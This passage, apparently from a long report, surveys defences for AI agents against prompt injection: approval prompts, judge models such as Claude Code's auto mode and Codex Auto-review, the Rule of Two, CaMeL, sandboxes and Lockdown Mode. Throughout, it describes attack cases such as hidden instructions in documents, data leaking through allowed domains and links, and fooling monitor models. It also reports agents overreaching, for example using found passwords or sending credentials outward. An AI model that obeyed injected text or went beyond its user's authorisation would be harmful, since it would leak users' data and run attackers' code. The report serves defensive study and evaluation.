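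The participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Even so, 35% of the participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet when the task didn't require it.

Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help. For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, for participants to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the group that reviewed all 18. A short session may not cause much fatigue, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a full working day.

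A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They blocked fewer of these actions than either other group but felt just as much in control.

An agent under an attacker's influence can also mislead the person supervising it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with compromised agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained hidden instructions. Only 8.6% noticed anything unusual when the sole warning was a notice at the start. An alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output raised this to 25%. Technical specialists did no better than other participants. The researchers measured whether people noticed a problem, not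 whether they approved an action, but a user who notices nothing has little reason to refuse. An approval prompt should therefore show the action the software is about to carry out, not the agent's description of it.

These habits are older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2010 to 2013 showing that few people read or understood the permission screens when installing an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked familiar. The same research found that the effect of a security warning depended heavily on its design. Salerno and colleagues cite later evidence that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

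### Keeping approval for rare, high-stakes actions

Defenders of human approval can accept all this as a case against asking about every action and still support asking rarely. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the August conference called for human oversight of high-risk actions. *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*, from ISACA, a professional association for technology governance, describes a model in which an agent must get a person's cryptographic sign-off before transferring money, deploying code or opening sensitive data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with auto mode available.

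Developers seem to want this arrangement. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But high stakes don't guarantee close attention. Wu and colleagues found that for six of seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, gave approval without close review more often than other developers did.

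The experiments partly support the defenders. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that people do better with fewer prompts, but 17% is still a low rate for the start of a session. The better screens that Hossain and colleagues tested produced a larger improvement, but they would be practical only if prompts were rare enough for people to spend half a minute on each. None of these experiments tested the defenders' proposal, an occasional, well-explained request about something the person would stand to lose.

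An approval prompt that appears rarely might also work by signalling that something needs attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. The participants often missed hidden defects while feeling confident, but readily found faults when a test had visibly failed.

The developer still has to decide which actions need approval. Bank transfers clearly do, but an email assistant sends messages all day, and any of them could carry private data to an attacker. Asking about every message would bring back the fatigue, while asking only about new recipients would mean fewer requests. Both rules also miss channels the developer hasn't thought of. The Superhuman leak, for example, went out through image loading.

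## Having a second model judge the first

If people stop paying attention to approval prompts, another model could answer them instead. A second-model judge is a general language model that reviews the actions another model proposes and allows or blocks them before they run. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarise the latest messages, and the assistant tries to send one of them to a stranger. A judge can compare the action with the request and detect that the user never asked the assistant to send anything. Unlike a person, it checks the hundredth action as thoroughly as the first.

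### Willison's essay against "more AI"

Within five days of Willison naming prompt injection, developers were suggesting that a model could screen incoming text for attacks or check another model's answer for signs of tampering. On 17 September 2022, Willison (2022) published the best-known argument against this idea, *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, which called the whole approach "fundamentally flawed". Three years later, in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) still did not expect reliable defences any time soon.

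One problem is that the judge has to read text the attacker may have written. An attacker can put instructions for both the assistant and the judge in the same message, as in an example by Marco Bueno that Willison cited. The judge is also a language model, and Willison described these as "impenetrable black boxes" that even their makers don't fully understand, so a developer who adds a second one has two components to worry about. Zabihi (2025), a co-founder of the vendor Superagent, argues that AI can now meaningfully defend agents but accepts that Willison's essay was mostly right about the systems of 2022. When developers asked GPT-3 to act as a guard, attackers could get past it with the same tricks that worked on the model it was guarding.

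A judge adds less protection when it shares the assistant's weaknesses. Suppose an injection fools the assistant 2% of the time and the judge misses 10% of harmful actions. If the two failures are independent, an attack gets past both 0.2% of the time. If whatever fools the assistant also fools the judge, the rate stays at 2%.

Willison also argued that nobody can prove that a judge catches every attack. Developers can be certain that parameterised queries, used correctly, prevent SQL injection. But if they patch a prompt injection vulnerability by adding another model, they can't know whether other vulnerabilities remain, and attackers will look for them.

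Willison also objected that a second model would raise false alarms. In the 2000s, web forums tried to stop malicious code by deleting anything that looked like an HTML tag, which made it impossible to discuss HTML. A model that rejected anything resembling an injection would likewise block a request to translate an article about prompt injection. Willison conceded that a filter that works 95% of the time might be good enough for some applications, and he ended the essay by saying he hoped he was wrong.

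Later research supports the worry about manipulation. Researchers often use a language model to rate whether an attack has succeeded, and this model can also be manipulated. An automated attacker rewarded for high ratings may learn to fool the rater instead of reaching its goal. Nasr and colleagues (2025) checked every successful attack by hand to make sure that none had exploited a weakness in the scoring. *AgentWatcher* (2026) reports a more direct test on a model that monitors an agent for injections. Surrounding an injection with text meant for the monitor could influence the monitor's decision.

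### Keeping hostile text away from the judge

People who favor using a judge have since changed what it reads. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, hides from the judge most of the text an attacker could have written. Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that, at launch, the judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 regardless of which model was doing the work. It now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

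Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* describes the order in which the program checks an action. Ordinary code first applies any rules the user has written to allow, forbid or ask about particular actions. The program can then usually read files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. Nearly everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to the judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deleting cloud storage in bulk and changing live systems.

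According to Anthropic, the judge works in two stages to save time and money. It first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, it reasons about the action before deciding again. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

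The judge is given the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It isn't given what the agent's tools return, because that is where an injection in a file or web page would be. It isn't given the agent's explanations either, because a hijacked agent's explanation might falsely state that the user had already agreed. In Anthropic's example, an injection in a file causes the agent to try to send a project's passwords to an outside address. The judge can catch this without reading the file, because sending the passwords out conflicts with what the user asked for.

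Hiding this text also deprives the judge of some useful information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the judge can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. But on balance, a shorter record seems to help. When Anthropic let the judge read the agent's explanations and the tool results, the judge did worse on a test of agents exceeding their instructions. A version given only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

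This design works best when the user's request is specific. "Summarise my latest messages" gives the email assistant no reason to send anything, so a judge could block a forwarded message without reading the email that prompted it. A vague request such as "deal with my new mail" makes the assistant's actions harder to check, as it does with Kale's signed records of requests.

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives it as a user message, so the task looks authorised even if an injection prompted it. Anthropic therefore has the judge check the task before the first agent hands it over and review the second agent's actions when it finishes.

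The agent still reads the hostile text, but a separate detector scans the agent's tool results and adds a warning to anything suspicious. To succeed, an injection has to hijack the agent despite any warning and make it take an action that the judge model classifies as both safe and wanted.

### Overreach without an attacker

Most of the figures Anthropic published in March 2026 concern agents that do harm without an attacker. An overeager agent understands its task but goes further than the user would accept, for example by using a password it happens to find. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of this from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It also ran the judge on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

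| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic could have shipped a stricter judge but chose one that interrupts people less.

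The 17% is a rough estimate from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases come from one company's staff and include only overreach that somebody noticed. They are weak evidence about injection, since nobody was trying to fool the agent or the judge. The artificial leaks are closer to an attack, but Anthropic's own researchers designed that test.

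In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might then try to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. An attacker could benefit from the same weakness if the harmful action resembles something the user requested.

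Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that had got past the judge, and Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened judge caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught.

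Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on unseen attacks suggests that the judge hadn't simply learned Apollo's examples. But the 7% includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the rate for new ones may be higher. Apollo designed its attacks to find failures, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

To get evidence from ordinary use, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better, but users had chosen their own settings and may have used them for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either setting leads to harm overall.

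### No successes in 720 attempts

The result that attracted the most attention was for prompt injection itself. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs kept its 72 scenarios hidden from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

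The company tested each product with its judge and in a mode with no judge. The Claude figures with the judge are for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, while the figure without it is an average for Anthropic's latest models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a judge | Attacks that succeeded with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without the judge's help. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test is good evidence that these models resist injections of this kind, but it provides almost no evidence about auto mode's judge, which had at most a couple of successful attacks to stop. Anthropic describes the results as "a measurement of the underlying model" because Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection and left out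 the protections in each company's browser extension.

OpenAI's worse result is more informative about judges. There were about 70% fewer successful attacks with Auto-review than in the unprotected mode, but the judge may not account for the whole reduction. Auto-review also confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system, which the unprotected mode lacks.

The attacks were unfamiliar to every model in the test, but Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. That could have made them more effective against other Claude models, or Anthropic's later training could have covered similar attacks. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone revised the attacks in response to auto mode's judge. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may already have been out of date.

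### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI had reported a much better figure for Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex can act freely inside its sandbox but needs approval to act outside it. A separate agent reviews each request, weighing what the user wanted and what harm the action could do. The researchers argue for a separate reviewer because an agent working to finish a task may treat an approval step as another obstacle.

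In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times.

A high approval rate alone does not measure safety, so Trębacz and colleagues also ran artificial tests. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of actions caused by injections. The second figure covers only attacks that ran an attacker's code, stole secrets or uploaded data. It fell to 90.2% when the researchers included attacks that deleted or altered data, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

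In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded. That figure would have been only about 0.1% if the reviewer had stopped 99.3% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol without protection. Part of the gap may come from actions that never reached the reviewer, which checks only those that need approval. OpenAI also wrote its own test cases, while Trajectory Labs used attacks that had to fool a model first. A buyer should probably give more weight to the outside test, although a competitor paid for it.

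### Testing the judge apart from the agent

An attack can fail because the judge blocks it or because the agent never tries the harmful action, and an ordinary attack success rate doesn't distinguish the two. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the defence directly. Its program takes a harmless task from AgentDojo and, at each point where the agent could act, presents the defence with actions that the task doesn't need and records which ones the defence would allow.

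In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and update the monthly rent payment. An injection in the notice tries to redirect a different payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same banking tool, so a defence has to examine the details of each change to tell them apart. If the agent ignores the injection, a normal test records a success for the defence, even if the defence would have let the attacker's change through.

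Sharma and colleagues score each defence by the share of unneeded actions it allows. They weight each action by the harm it could do, from 1 for a read that affects only the user to 27 for an irreversible payment or other action involving someone else. They also measure how many necessary actions the defence allows, because one that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The team tested five defences, including auto mode, and found large differences that neither attack success nor task completion predicted. Two defences allowed almost the same amount of unneeded access, but their task completion rates differed by 37 percentage points. The scores also changed when the team used a different model to make the decisions or asked the same questions again.

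Narisetty and colleagues make a related criticism of defences that check an agent's actions instead of its text. They argue that current confidence in these defences is premature, because researchers still tend to test them on fixed lists of attacks, as they did with earlier defences that later failed.

### The new default and an attack in August

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It gave administrators of larger organisations more time to review the change, but later versions start in auto mode on every plan. A few weeks before the change, Anthropic's Cat Wu had said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

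In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all approval prompts but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. Its August case for making it the default rested on how people behave in practice, including the study in which paid testers approved most dangerous commands. The two positions are compatible because very few users review every action carefully, though the default also applies to those who do.

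Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that ran an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Anthropic told him the behaviour was as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature that relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

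Rehberger tested three versions of the attack only five times each, so the success rates are approximate, but even the least successful version worked three times. Willison first described the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic case because the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's website. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the result from Trajectory Labs, which tested only injections. Attackers aren't limited to injections, though, and hostile code that runs on a user's computer is just as harmful without one.

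### The 2022 objections after auto mode

The essay's objection that a judge reads the attacker's text applies much less to auto mode than to the judges of 2022. An attacker can no longer address the judge in an email or on a web page, but can still influence it indirectly, because a hijacked agent writes the actions that the judge reviews. To get past the judge, the attacker has to make the agent do something that looks like what the user wanted. Anthropic's tests suggest that this is still possible, since the judge's most common mistake was misreading the user's consent.

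False alarms have become a much smaller problem. Auto mode's judge blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, and after a mistaken block the agent usually has to make one more attempt rather than abandon the task. However, the 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose work may be unusually familiar to the people who tuned the judge.

It is less clear how many weaknesses the judge and the agent share. Fewer attacks on Codex succeeded with Auto-review, which suggests that the two don't always fail together, but the sandbox may account for part of the drop. Too few attacks fooled the Claude agent to test this. A better test would let attackers revise their injections against the agent and the judge together, over hundreds of attempts, and measure how often each failed.

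Even with the new results, nobody can show that a judge has no gaps, and both companies now accept this. Anthropic writes in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Trębacz and colleagues, whose own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, don't expect systems of this type to provide deterministic guarantees. The essay accepts that 95% is good enough for some applications, so a judge may still be reasonable there, particularly where the alternative is no review at all. For agents that could do serious harm, Willison responded to the August figures by asking for more independent confirmation and looking for a practical way to run them without access to dangerous tools or private data.

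## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Like Willison, most critics of prompts, detectors and judges prefer to keep dangerous tools and private data away from agents. They assume an injection will sometimes fool the model, so they limit the consequences with deterministic controls, which are restrictions that ordinary code enforces. These controls work the same way whatever an attacker gets the model to do.

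Eini's permission checks are deterministic, but they let an email assistant do anything its user is allowed to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns companies that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't establish what anyone has authorised it to do there.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a test that shows why a company might want firmer limits. An Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the colleague had pasted in the prompt, a judge comparing the agent's actions with the user's request would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the agent's environment could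 have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials out of reach.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an agent needs such limits. The three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If any one is missing, an injection may still fool the model, but the attacker can't use it to steal private data.

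The email assistant has all three as soon as it connects to a mailbox, because anyone can send mail there. The means of sending data out is the easiest to overlook. Even without permission to send mail, an assistant might leak data by loading an image or displaying a link that the user clicks. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks since 2023, and noted that vendors had usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took. Vendors can't do this for users who combine tools themselves, for instance by connecting a tool that reads private files to one that posts to the web.

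Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers injections that delete files or make payments.

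Meta applies the rule to an email bot much like the assistant in this report's example.

| Property removed | How the email assistant would work | What its user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anybody else |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs without the real mailbox, for example in a test environment | Nearly everything |
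| Changing things or communicating | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to new people |

An email assistant could do very little without access to private data. Letting it read only messages from trusted senders is more practical, but a trusted friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. The remaining option is to restrict sending, which requires either a list of allowed recipients or human approval, which worked poorly in Anthropic's study.

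The rule can be less restrictive than it appears, because an agent may change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it could research a question on the web and then permanently switch off outside communication before opening internal documents. An injection from the web would still be in the model's context, but the model couldn't send the documents out. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as a false statement in a summary, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without thinking.

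### Choosing the actions before reading the text

An agent can keep more of its abilities if the attacker's text arrives too late to affect what it does. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger a harmful action. David C's rule of dropping to the author's privileges blocks actions after the agent has read a stranger's text. Most of these designs instead choose the actions before the agent reads the text, or keep the text away from the model that chooses them.

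The researchers, who include staff from IBM, Google and several universities, doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models. They propose six patterns for agents that do less. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Very little, as the model reads no outside text |
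| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | The contents of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The text that the reading model produces |
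| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | The contents of the program's actions |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Anything that doesn't depend on the user's request, which is the only source of injections this pattern addresses |

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A stranger's calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

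Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. That seems right for the schedule request, but it is optimistic for an open-ended request such as "deal with my new mail".

A fixed plan also gives less protection when the user asks the assistant to answer a stranger's emailed request for information. The model that drafts the reply has to work with both the stranger's email and the user's private mail. An injection could lead it to add other private information, perhaps in invisible characters, while the action and recipient still matched the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that this risk remains with two models, and that even a vigilant user who checked the draft might miss the hidden text.

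### From two models to CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using separate models to read untrusted text and to take actions. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and has no tools. When it summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a label. The privileged model can use that label to tell the software to display the summary, without receiving the summary itself. An attacker's text therefore reaches only the model that can't act, though both models may be equally easy to fool.

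Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. An injection in the notes could make that model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker without any change to its plan.

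The DeepMind researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, designed CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
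2. The program fetches the email and has the quarantined model extract an address from it. The privileged model sees neither the email nor the address.
3. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records where each value came from. Since the email is untrusted, so is the address taken from it.
4. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks the recipient against a policy. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter can stop and ask.

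CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Hardy's capabilities were references that granted access to a file, while CaMeL's are tags attached to each value that record its source and who may read it. A policy can use these tags to forbid, for instance, sending a document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

Willison, who had spent years criticising proposed fixes, called CaMeL the first credible one that didn't just add more AI. It still uses two models, but its protection doesn't depend on either detecting an attack.

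Even specialists have misread CaMeL's design. Sander Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, whose contests have collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. Schulhoff's post *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* is broadly critical of security products. It recommends CaMeL but describes it as choosing permissions to suit each request. On this reading, a request for a summary would get permission to read mail, and a request to forward some messages would get permission to read and send. Schulhoff concluded that CaMeL fails in the second case, because instructions injected into an email could then exploit the permission to send.

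On 10 February 2026 Schulhoff added a note calling this "a mischaracterization" and confirming that the attack doesn't work against CaMeL. The attack needs more than an agent with permission to send email, because the model that decides what to send never reads the emails. If someone with Schulhoff's experience can miss this, a company buying an agent may struggle to tell whether a product implements the whole design or only the permission scheme.

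### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other researchers' tests support this claim on security, but the protected agents fail at much of their ordinary work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own defence completed 59, though a few attacks got past it. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the test, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

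In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded.

Garby and colleagues also examined all 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack to work out which part of the design was stopping the attacks. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary of recent transactions. Planning before reading is generally enough to stop these attacks, without tracking data.

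The results for *SPA* (2026), another design that plans first, suggest that the tracking causes most of the loss in usefulness. Without it, the agent completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With it, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29% of the tasks. A developer might reasonably accept the 0.4% to avoid losing nearly half of the completed tasks. But the attacks in AgentDojo weren't written for agents that plan first, and an attacker who knew the design would probably try to change the data in a planned action instead of adding a new action.

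Planning first can also fail when the plan is too flexible. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's privileged model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that the file's contents determined which tool ran. With the policies off, this gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

Garby and colleagues built an agent that avoids most of the drop in completed tasks by letting the program explicitly mark some untrusted data as trusted. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had met the same case and considered it outside what their system was meant to prevent. Tracking can show that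 the payment details came from an untrusted file, but the user had asked the agent to follow that file's instructions.

Models may complete more tasks as they get better at writing plans, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids. Garby and colleagues cite a test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21. The researchers who ran the test thought many of the tasks involved "flows that no secure policy would admit".

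Work on a computer screen is harder still to plan in advance, because the program has to allow for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on its interpreter tracking every way information can move. Garby and colleagues found two gaps. The first is that the interpreter updates a value's tags only when the program changes that value, but leaving it unchanged can also reveal something. If a program clears a flag only when an account balance is low, a flag that is still set reveals that the balance is high. The second is that code outside the interpreter can restart a program after a policy stops it. Each refusal may reveal only one yes-or-no fact about private data, but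 repeated attempts can reveal much more.

Programmers can correct these mistakes, and researchers have known about such problems since the 1970s. But CaMeL has no mathematical proof ruling out other mistakes, and its creators called such a proof a crucial direction for future work. Garby and colleagues wrote one for their own system and had a computer check it. Their proof assumes that the developer has labelled the sources of data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

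A larger gap appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents. CaMeL protected each one, but no policies limited what data they could send. One agent searched a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the database caused the messaging agent to email the summary to an outsider as well.

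Each agent had followed its own rules. The coordinating agent kept the database text away from its privileged model but then included that text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. This recreated the original problem of prompt injection, in which trusted instructions and untrusted text are joined into one message.

The team included Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators. The team's repair makes agents send instructions and data to each other separately, and keeps the tags on the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. Agents completed fewer tasks with the repair, though the drop was only modest for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that even a 0.2% success rate can hide a structural flaw, since the attack on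 the job applicants' data depended on how the agents were connected and not on an unlucky response.

### Lockdown Mode

Some people can now switch off the riskier features of the assistant they use. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for people likely to face serious attacks, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

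Lockdown Mode mainly restricts the last part of the trifecta, the ability to send data out. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, because a live request could carry private data to whoever runs the site. It can't retrieve images from the web or download files, and the features that carry out long research projects or operate websites are turned off. Code enforces these limits, so they still apply if an injection manipulates the model.

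According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, several risks remain:

- Injections can still arrive in stored web pages and uploaded files, and can still make an answer wrong.
- The setting has no effect on network access in Codex.
- In workplaces that manage their own accounts, it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps, so administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow.
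- Users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

The gap for connected apps matters most for an email assistant at work. An administrator who allows it to send mail reopens a route for leaking data that Lockdown Mode was meant to close. OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose results an attacker might be able to see, which clearly includes sending an email to an arbitrary address. On a personal account, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services where that access conflicts with its protections, so the assistant probably couldn't send mail at all.

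Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it doesn't rely on an AI system that an attacker could fool. But he pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, so most will presumably keep those defaults.

### Sandboxes and lists of permitted sites

A less drastic approach is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and restrict what passes in and out. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because actions that can't reach anything important no longer need approval. Rehberger, who ran an attacker's code in auto mode, recommends that people who leave coding agents unattended use a sandbox, restrict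 outgoing traffic and keep passwords and keys out of the agent's reach.

An agent with no network access is safe from many attacks but can't do much research or use online services, so developers often give agents access to a list of permitted sites. Anthropic did this for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that it released in January 2026. Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could access only the folders its user had chosen.

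Within two days, researchers at PromptArmor had found a way to get files out. The list had to include Anthropic's service, because Cowork couldn't work without it. But that service also stores files for other customers, and the software checked only where the data was going, not whose account would receive it. A hidden instruction in a document could therefore make Cowork send the user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic later wrote that the sandbox had worked perfectly but the data had still left.

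The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that, according to PromptArmor, Rehberger had already found the same flaw in Anthropic's chat product and the company had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic has since added a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials.

Anthropic now thinks of each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because it permits everything that anyone can do at that site. Those capabilities are much harder to review than a list of names, since a developer who permits a well-known company's site may not know all the services that run there, and those services can change. The trusted Google address in the Superhuman leak was the same kind of gap.

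Rules about individual links can fail too. Anthropic's Claude chat app limited the pages that Claude could open, so that an attacker couldn't make it put private data into a web address. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul used this exception in 2026 to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The attack worked because Claude's choice of links could convey information. Anthropic removed the exception.

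In both cases the code worked as written, but its developers had not foreseen what their rule allowed. An attack that exploits such a flaw may work every time, whereas an injection against a well-trained model usually fails. But the repair also works every time, and an attacker can't get around it by rewording a message. Anthropic found that widely used components such as the virtual machine held up and that the weak point was its own new code for filtering traffic. A company that builds its own controls should expect similar mistakes.

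Isolation can also work against a company's other defences. Cowork's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Writing policies for agents that need all three

Users also have to write security policies that define what the code should allow, and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's main limitations. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admitted that he still doesn't fully understand the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, and he was nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to do similar work.

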